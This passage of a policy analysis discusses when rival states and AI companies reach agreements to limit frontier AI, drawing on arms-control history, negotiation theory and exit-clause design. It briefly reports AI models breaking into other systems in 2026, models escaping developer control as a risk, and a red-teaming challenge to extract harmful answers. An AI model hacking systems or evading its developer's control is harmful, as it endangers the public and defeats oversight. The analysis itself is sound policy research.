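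The two countries may need a guarantor less than rebels do. If they paused frontier development, each would keep its chips and researchers and could start again if the other cheated. A guarantor would matter much more if a few months of secret work could produce a lead the other side could never close, because a country that kept its promise would then be nearly as exposed as a disarmed rebel.

American companies have a possible guarantor in their own government. It easily meets Walter's second condition but not the third, because it hasn't announced what it would do to a company that broke the Accord.

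A joint commission would be easier to set up than a guarantee because it doesn't need a third party. The dialogue the United States and China announced in September could become one if it met regularly and were responsible for handling suspected violations. American and Soviet officials took six years to settle the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute in similar meetings, so an AI commission would have to work much faster.

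## When are agreements reached?

The Soviet Union refused to freeze its missiles in 1964 but agreed to limit them in 1972. Better satellites and a more equal balance of power explain some of that change. Diplomats often say that the time is or isn't right for a deal, and political scientists have tried to work out what makes it right. Their answers include pain, political upheaval, fear and ignorance.

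### When the present hurts

In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) argues that rivals negotiate seriously only when they see both a "mutually hurting stalemate" and a way out. In such a stalemate, neither side can win by escalating, and the deadlock is painful for both. Seeing a way out means sensing that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps but isn't essential. When both conditions hold, the parties often take up proposals that have been around for years.

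El Salvador's civil war is one of Zartman's examples. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital, but failed to start a popular uprising. The government's supporters learned that the army couldn't protect them. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, later wrote that the offensive had made the conflict ripe for a negotiated solution.

De Soto wrote this ten years after the offensive, and ripeness is much easier to recognise afterwards. Critics call the idea circular, because people tend to conclude that a moment was ripe because talks succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look for independent signs, such as casualty figures and leaders' statements that they can't bear more fighting.

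That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. Some parties negotiate only to rest, rearm or please outsiders, and Zartman doesn't count this as a real search for agreement. A supporter of the theory can therefore always say that talks begun without a hurting stalemate weren't serious. Zartman also accepts that the theory can't forecast when a ripe moment will come.

Pain can also make people more stubborn. During the 1979–81 hostage crisis, Iran's leaders treated American pressure as a reason to resist. A stalemate may also lead to talks but not to an agreement. In *Ripeness revisited* (2007), Zartman added that the parties need an outcome that attracts them both before they will conclude a deal.

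This theory may fit an AI race poorly because the race could hurt rivals very little until something goes badly wrong. A company or country that is ahead may even benefit from it. If rivals wait until the race hurts them both, they may be too late to prevent the harm.

### When a rival is changing

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) argues that arms control agreements become more likely when a country goes through domestic upheaval, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest, because its rivals become less sure what it will do. Vaynman collected about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or fewer than one a year, which makes them only slightly more common than wars between states.

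The effect depends on what the rivals believed before. States that trusted each other may have been holding back informally, and will now want a written agreement with light monitoring in case things change. Vaynman calls this hedging. States that expected each other to cheat had no agreement. They may now think one is worth trying, but only with heavy monitoring, which Vaynman calls risking.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose an arms race is worth 0 points to a state, and informal restraint is worth 10 if its rival is honest and −12 if the rival cheats. Light monitoring changes these to 9 and −7. Heavy monitoring limits the damage from cheating to −1, but it exposes so many secrets that a deal with an honest rival is worth only 3.

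| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 7.4 | 2.6 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 1.8 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −3.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 | Heavy monitoring |
| 90% | −9.8 | −5.4 | −0.6 | Arms race |

When states become less sure of each other, friends might raise their estimate of the chance that the other will cheat from 10% to 30%, while enemies might lower theirs from 90% to 60%. The new leader doesn't have to be a reformer for this to happen, because upheaval can hardly worsen the expectations of a state that already thinks its enemy is 90% likely to cheat.

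The example also suggests that reaching an agreement shouldn't always count as a success. Friends who hedge were already holding back, so their new agreement adds monitoring but may not add restraint.

In an earlier dissertation with the same title, Vaynman (2014) tested the theory on agreements from 1816 to 2007. Leadership changes and unrest both made an agreement more likely after controlling for other causes, and the effect on monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship, as expected. Still, upheaval is far more common than arms control, so it doesn't help a negotiator much in predicting whether a particular year will bring an agreement. Unrest may also change a government's priorities, for example by forcing it to spend less on its army, and the agreement might then result from that change rather than from its rivals' doubts.

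Vaynman's main case is the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met to discuss the stalled negotiations and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in the 1986 elections. Three months later, the two governments signed the treaty, which included intrusive inspections.

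Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. The timing fits, but a simpler explanation is that Gorbachev had become willing to make a deal and admit inspectors. A better test would be a case where a new leader wanted a deal no more than the old one did, but rivals couldn't be sure of this.

The INF Treaty is stronger evidence that rivals can reach agreements without first having good relations. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it while relations were tense and the Soviets were still violating earlier agreements. But SALT I in 1972 and the Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons in 2002 came in calmer times. Egel and Vaynman conclude that there is "no perfect moment for arms control".

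### After a scare

The best-known scare that led to agreements is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which came shortly before the hotline and the partial nuclear test ban of 1963. Weisiger (2024) writes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the threat of nuclear war was not fully understood until the crisis.

The crisis was more directly connected to the hotline than to the test ban. Messages between the leaders had taken hours to get through during the crisis, and a hotline was an obvious fix. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958 but couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. They never resolved this, and instead left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. The crisis may have given both governments a reason to finish the negotiations, but it didn't make inspections any more acceptable.

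Other scares seem not to have led to agreements. In 1983 Soviet officials reportedly feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack. Weisiger doubts that this incident, or the Cold War's false alarms, made governments much more open to arms control. The INF Treaty followed four years later, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader. A crisis could also make a government less open to arms control, by convincing it that nuclear threats work.

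One difference is that the Cuban crisis was public and both leaders knew how close they were to war, while Able Archer was much less visible at the time. The Three Mile Island accident was also highly visible, and the companies operating nuclear plants set up their joint inspection body within the year. However, historians who study a treaty look for the crisis before it, and fewer people study near misses that led to no agreement. The link between scares and agreements is therefore probably weaker than the famous cases suggest.

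### What nobody knows yet

A deal can be easier to reach when neither side knows who will win the race. A country that expects to win will refuse equal terms, but before either side has a lead, both can accept them because either might end up needing them.

Not knowing where danger begins has the opposite effect. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this in experiments designed to resemble climate negotiations, in which a group must do enough together to avoid a catastrophe. Players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much they had to do to prevent it.

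Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They put 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 chips costing €0.10 each and up to 10 costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, everyone lost €15. The students announced non-binding pledges before contributing, and in most versions a computer chose the threshold at random afterwards.

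When the threshold was 150 chips, the group could avoid the loss if each student gave 15. Each student then spent €6 and earned €7.50 from the group's chips, so cooperation was worthwhile. The table shows the results for ten groups in each version.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 chips, known in advance | 8 of 10 | 98% |
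| Between 145 and 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| Between 140 and 160 | None | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | None | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | None for certain, and one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The sharp drop after the second row is what the theory predicts. Suppose a group is about to contribute enough to be completely safe, and one student considers holding back an expensive chip. This saves €0.95, because the chip costs €1 and returns €0.05. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip adds a 10% risk of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average, so the student should contribute. If the range is 20 chips wide, the missing chip adds only a 5% risk, worth €0.75, and holding back pays. In general, cooperation can hold only if

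width of the range ≤ loss ÷ (cost of a chip − its return) = 15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

Better knowledge may therefore barely improve cooperation until it is precise enough. Shrinking the range from 100 chips to 20 made the students' information five times as precise, but still no group avoided the loss. By the formula, a larger potential loss would also help. If the students stood to lose €100, even the widest range in the experiment could support cooperation.

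Unlike students in a laboratory, governments can negotiate for years and punish each other. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that penalties, like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, are needed when the threshold is too uncertain to deter countries from crossing it. But agreement on AI could be harder, because nobody can put a credible range on the capability at which a model becomes catastrophic, and one reckless developer might cross the line alone, however careful the others were.

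Even a vague warning may increase cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

### Early or late?

These two kinds of ignorance create a dilemma about when to limit a new technology. Early on, nobody knows who will win, and few businesses or armies depend on the technology, as with the first satellites. By the time everyone understands the danger, the likely winner may be obvious and the technology may be widely used.

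The best time to reach an agreement probably depends on the rule. Governments can agree to share test results or report accidents without knowing where danger begins, so they lose little by starting early. They need a better idea of where it begins to set a numerical limit on capability, and if rivals adopt a limit too soon, it may be so arbitrary that nobody defends it. But waiting is also risky, because one side could gain a lead in the meantime and no longer accept equal limits.

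### Treaties that governments sign but don't ratify

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements to see how many governments sign and then fail to ratify. The analysis came from the same two-day Uppsala research sprint as the verification scores described earlier.

In their data, 33 states (25%) had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it. The shares were 28% for the treaty banning nuclear weapons and 27% for the Outer Space Treaty. Some of these numbers are out of date. The UN figures they also cite give 25 unratified signatures out of 143 for the Arms Trade Treaty (17%) and 21 out of 95 for the nuclear ban (22%).

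The features tested were the number of verification mechanisms, whether the treaty had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it had two parties or more than two. None had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, so there is no sign that tough inspections deter governments from ratifying. But a handful of agreements account for most of the gap, which leaves few cases to learn from. Governments that dislike inspections may also never sign.

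Andersson Sundén and colleagues think domestic politics is the real cause. They base this on individual cases and earlier research, because their data contain no measure of domestic politics. The United States is the clearest case. Ratifying a treaty there takes two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected a complete nuclear test ban in 1999. *Ratification Premium* finds that even when ratification succeeds, American leaders who favour arms control partly offset cuts to the weapons a treaty covers with increases in areas it doesn't cover.

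Delay makes ratification riskier because governments change. If opponents of a treaty had a 20% chance of taking power each year, a four-year delay would give them a 59% chance of being able to block it. Upheaval can help rivals sign an agreement, as Vaynman argues, but it can also prevent them from ratifying it later.

### Why September 2026?

The United States and China announced their AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, a few days before six companies signed the White House Accord. Both followed that summer's disclosures about AI models breaking into other systems. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the White House's August meeting with leading AI companies also came after several such incidents.

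The summer's incidents explain the Accord fairly well, especially its line about hacking, and they probably sped it up. But they can't have started the White House's shift toward safety or Trump's AI talks with Xi, which were both under way before the summer. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the White House's new testing agreements as a sharp change from innovation without guardrails. Trump and Xi revived their AI talks the same month. Trump signed his order on voluntary vetting in early June, less than two weeks after postponing a similar policy that he feared would weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday (2026).

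Zartman's theory fits less well, because neither government seemed to feel stuck. CBS News reported that Trump said the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and wouldn't slow down. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that he had written before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. The Accord didn't call for companies to stop racing either. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A supporter of Zartman could reply that the parties agreed to so little because they didn't feel stuck.

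Vaynman's theory doesn't fit well either. Neither country had a new leader. Under the theory, rivals who take a risk on each other should demand heavy monitoring, but the incident channel has none. This isn't a very fair test, though, because the channel doesn't limit anything, so neither side had much to gain by cheating.

The parties' knowledge explains the content of the agreements better than their timing. Trump thought he knew who would win, and nobody could say at what level of capability AI becomes dangerous, so it isn't surprising that neither text limits how capable AI can become. But both were also true in the spring. The US-China announcement may have come when it did simply because Xi was visiting Washington and both leaders wanted something to announce.

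The theories also suggest different times for the next opportunity. If Vaynman's is right, it could come in January 2029, when a new American president takes office, or when China's leader changes. If scares matter most, it could come at any time. Negotiators had already spent years on a test ban when the Cuban missile crisis made their governments want one, and they still had to leave out underground tests because they hadn't settled how to inspect them. After a serious AI accident, governments would likewise have to rely on whatever inspection methods were ready.

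## Do terms for revising and leaving help an agreement last?

A deal that suits both sides when they sign it may stop suiting one of them a few years later. Negotiators can prepare for this with several kinds of terms.

| Term | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | The agreement ends on a set date unless the parties renew it | New START, ten years |
| Scheduled review | The parties meet at set intervals to discuss changes | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every five years |
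| Amendment by vote | A majority can change the rules for everyone | Montreal Protocol, for faster cuts in chemicals it already covers |
| Escape clause | A party may suspend a duty for a while under stated conditions | World Trade Organization, temporary tariffs when a surge of imports harms an industry |
| Withdrawal clause | A party may leave after giving notice | Paris climate agreement, one year |
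| Trigger | An event starts or ends a duty | The 2023 White House commitments, which were to last until regulations covered the same issues |

A limit on AI training would need frequent revision because better algorithms would keep weakening it. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, an unchanged limit would be 32 times looser after five years.

### Why a short agreement can be a stronger promise

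Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a government's permanent promise is often no more serious than a five-year one. When nobody can predict who will gain from an agreement, a permanent one gives whoever loses out a reason to break it. A short agreement is easier to keep because governments will soon have a chance to renegotiate.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries expected to grow much more coffee and wanted flexibility. They agreed to a limited term, after which they would negotiate again. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The cooperation continued for about 25 years, although each agreement was temporary.

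The same could happen with AI. Suppose a limit gives two countries 20 points a year, split equally. After five years, one country will gain 25 points a year and the other will lose 5, but nobody knows which. Both might sign a permanent limit, since each expects 10 points on average, but the loser would later want to break it. If the limit expires after five years, they can bargain over the 20 points again.

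A shorter deal can also be quicker to reach. In Fearon's model, the patient pair of companies took an average of ten years to settle because better terms were worth holding out for. If the deal lasted only five years, the same reasoning gives a wait of about four years, but the companies would have to negotiate again each time the deal expired.

Koremenos tested the argument about uncertainty on a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty collection. The full sample has 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers judged what problems each agreement faced, and a separate group recorded its terms. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty about how the benefits would turn out. According to Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent*, the typical agreement has a fixed term, and 96% have some kind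 of flexibility.

Fixed terms are more common where the future is harder to predict. Over 80% of the economic agreements had one, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2009) reported high uncertainty in 80% of economic agreements and 48% of environmental ones in an earlier sample of 145 agreements. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) also used statistical tests to link fixed terms to uncertainty and to governments' dislike of risk.

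These results show when governments choose fixed terms, but not whether fixed terms make cooperation last. The coffee agreements are evidence that they do, but only from one case. *Design in Context* (2014) reanalysed the 2005 data and found that time limits were also more common between partners that already had agreements with each other. Those partners may find it easier to renew a deal, so a fixed term could be riskier for countries with little history of cooperation, such as the United States and China on AI.

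### When an exit weakens the promise

An end date makes cheating more tempting as it approaches. If the two companies from earlier earn their points monthly and cheating takes four months to detect, a company that skips testing in the last four months gains 8 extra points (5 a month instead of 3), and its rival can respond only by refusing to renew.

Ignoring discounting, even a 7% chance of a five-year renewal is enough to keep the company honest. But if cheating gives the company a lasting lead, so that it gets 2.5 points a month after the deal ends instead of 1, it will stay honest only if it thinks the chance of renewal is at least 82%. A fixed term is therefore safest when both sides expect to renew and a cheater can't keep what it gained, but a limit on frontier models may meet neither condition.

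The worry about a withdrawal clause is that a party will leave as soon as the deal becomes inconvenient. A notice period limits the damage by giving the others time to prepare, and it can outlast the government that wanted to leave. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement allowed no withdrawals in its first three years and then required a year's notice. The country left in November 2020, the day after Trump lost an election to an opponent who wanted to rejoin, and was out for only 107 days.

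*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal. But an easy exit may matter more to a country that expects to become stronger. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats withdrawal clauses and end dates as concessions that states can offer a rising power to get its agreement. China might want such a concession before accepting a limit that left it behind in AI.

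### How START and New START ended

In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, their first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. It had a 15-year term, and the parties could extend it by five years. Either could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

The United States and Russia let START expire in December 2009 before its successor was ready, and American inspectors lost access to Russian nuclear bases for over a year. The successor, New START, had a ten-year term, could be extended by up to five years, and allowed either country to withdraw on three months' notice. Because the treaty provided for an extension, President Biden could agree to one with Russia within two weeks of taking office in 2021, without another Senate vote.

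Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and accused the United States of not complying. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

New START's exit terms set its end date and made the treaty harder to save, because the parties had used their only extension and would have needed a new agreement. But those terms don't explain why Russia stopped cooperating. Russia suspended the treaty even though it had no clause for suspension, so a stricter withdrawal clause probably wouldn't have helped.

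An unlimited term might not have kept New START in force either. The table shows how five treaties ended or lost a member. It draws partly on the survey of exit terms in Finke (2026), *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years or so | Two years, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
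| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months, after "extraordinary events" | The United States left in 2002 |
| START (1991) | 15 years, extendable | Six months, after "extraordinary events" | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Three months, after "extraordinary events" | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice again in 2025 |

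Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia was complying with the missile defence treaty when the United States left it. American officials wanted to build defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea, and the requirement to cite "extraordinary events" when withdrawing did little to stop them.

Perkovich suggests that cheating and withdrawal can both be signs of a deeper problem. If the military balance shifts so that an agreement favours one side, the other becomes interested in cheating or leaving unless the two sides adjust the terms. This supports Koremenos's case for renegotiation, but an end date only gives rivals an occasion to renegotiate and doesn't guarantee a new agreement. When New START expired in 2026, the United States and Russia had not agreed on a replacement.

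### Which arms control agreements last longest?

*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Denver, compared 29 arms control agreements that had entered into force. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of features that go with an outcome. Budlong recorded whether each agreement had a body for settling disputes, verification, at least one nuclear-armed member and a way of transferring technology, and classed agreements as long-lasting if they had lasted more than 24 years.

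| Feature | Agreements with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed member | 23 of 29 | Necessary for a long life |
| Dispute body | 14 of 29 | Helps, but not necessary |
| Verification | 12 of 29 | Its absence helps, but is not necessary |
| Technology transfer | 2 of 29 | Its absence is necessary |

The result on technology transfer is very weak because it depends on only two agreements. One set up the US-Soviet hotline in 1963, which the two countries later upgraded rather than abandoned.

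The result on verification is more surprising, but it may be weak evidence about whether verification helps. An agreement can survive because nobody can prove that anyone is cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted half a century despite the Soviet Union's secret violations. Two of the long-lived agreements without verification are voluntary groups of countries that coordinate nuclear exports, and these groups have less to verify than a limit on missiles does. Budlong doesn't claim that dropping verification makes agreements last, and suggests that there may be an ideal amount of verification.

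The thesis also can't show whether end dates matter, because Budlong didn't control for them and counted a treaty as still in force if another had replaced it. By this rule, START was still in force in 2021, although it had expired in 2009. Most of the agreements that didn't fit the overall pattern were too young to have lasted 24 years.

At the Uppsala research sprint in April 2026, Josephine Schwab compared the triggers in nuclear agreements with those in chemical and biological weapons agreements to see whether the nuclear triggers have a distinct design that AI agreements could copy. Schwab included only agreements since 1963 that the United States, Russia or China had signed. Comparing designs can't show which triggers make agreements last, but automatic triggers have a practical advantage, because a suspected cheat or its allies may be able to block an inspection that needs a vote.

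### When should a limit on AI end?

Finke examines a signed agreement between NATO's members and China that limits the computing used to train a model. Nobody can physically enforce the limit. None of the eight treaties in Finke's survey has a term for ending it once its goal is achieved. Their terms for ending mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Finke rates seven options by four criteria: how well a condition captures whether AI has become safe enough (accuracy), how clearly the parties can tell that someone has met the condition (verifiability), how much freedom a country keeps (sovereignty), and how well similar terms have worked before (precedent).

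| When the limit loosens or ends | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| After a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| When a country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| When AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| When a joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
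| When safety research and society are ready | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| When the parties agree on conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. Finke rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that it can be unclear whether to blame an AI system, its user or its manufacturer. A country that wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

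Readiness is the most accurate condition for relaxing a limit, but it is hard to test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. No one succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. Governments that had relaxed a limit after the first result would have overestimated the system's safety.

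Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. This is a sensible way to avoid settling everything at the start, but a country that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. If the limit instead continued until everyone agreed to end it, a country that was ahead could keep it in force indefinitely, so the rule for handling disagreement may matter more than which conditions the parties discuss.

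Finke would also let countries withdraw on four months' notice, mainly in case an outsider caught up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the signatories would have time to respond. Without such an outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty had a withdrawal clause, and Japan used it.

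### Company promises that depend on rivals

AI companies have written similar exits into their own safety policies. The table shows what four versions allowed if a rival was less careful.

| Policy | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, after consulting governments |
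| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, while admitting the risk and pressing the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make its use of the planned protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

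Anthropic made its exit terms much broader between 2023 and 2024, changing the trigger from a rogue state to an ordinary competitor. The company has since dropped its guarantee altogether.

Clauses that release companies from a safeguard when a rival lapses can help sustain restraint, as the threat of retaliation does. A company is more willing to promise a safeguard if it won't be stuck with it alone, and its rivals may be more careful if they know their own lapse would release everyone else. But these clauses can also let one company's lapse lead the whole industry to drop the safeguard.

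Suppose five companies use a safeguard, and each has a 10% chance per year of dropping it for its own reasons. If their promises are independent, an average of 4.5 companies will still have the safeguard after a year. If a clause instead lets every company leave once one does, and the rest then drop the safeguard too, there is a 59% chance that all five keep it for the year, and the average falls to about 3. The clause raises the average above 4.5 only if fear of a collapse cuts each company's chance of dropping the safeguard first to about 2% or less.

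Fear of a collapse can't restrain a developer that never had the safeguard. If a Chinese company without the safeguard triggers OpenAI's clause, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards without getting the Chinese company to strengthen its own.

The usual defence is that holding back achieves little once someone else has released an equally dangerous model. This is fairly convincing when one model is enough to create the danger, for example by making instructions for a biological weapon publicly available. It is much less convincing when each model might escape its developer's control, because two models that each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe are about twice as dangerous as one.

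OpenAI's clause has some protection against misuse. Before relaxing a safeguard, the company has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI makes these judgements itself, and it can't easily see what protections a competitor uses internally. An outside evaluator could check these judgements before the safeguard changed, and the exception could expire automatically unless the evaluator confirmed that the rival still had no comparable protection.
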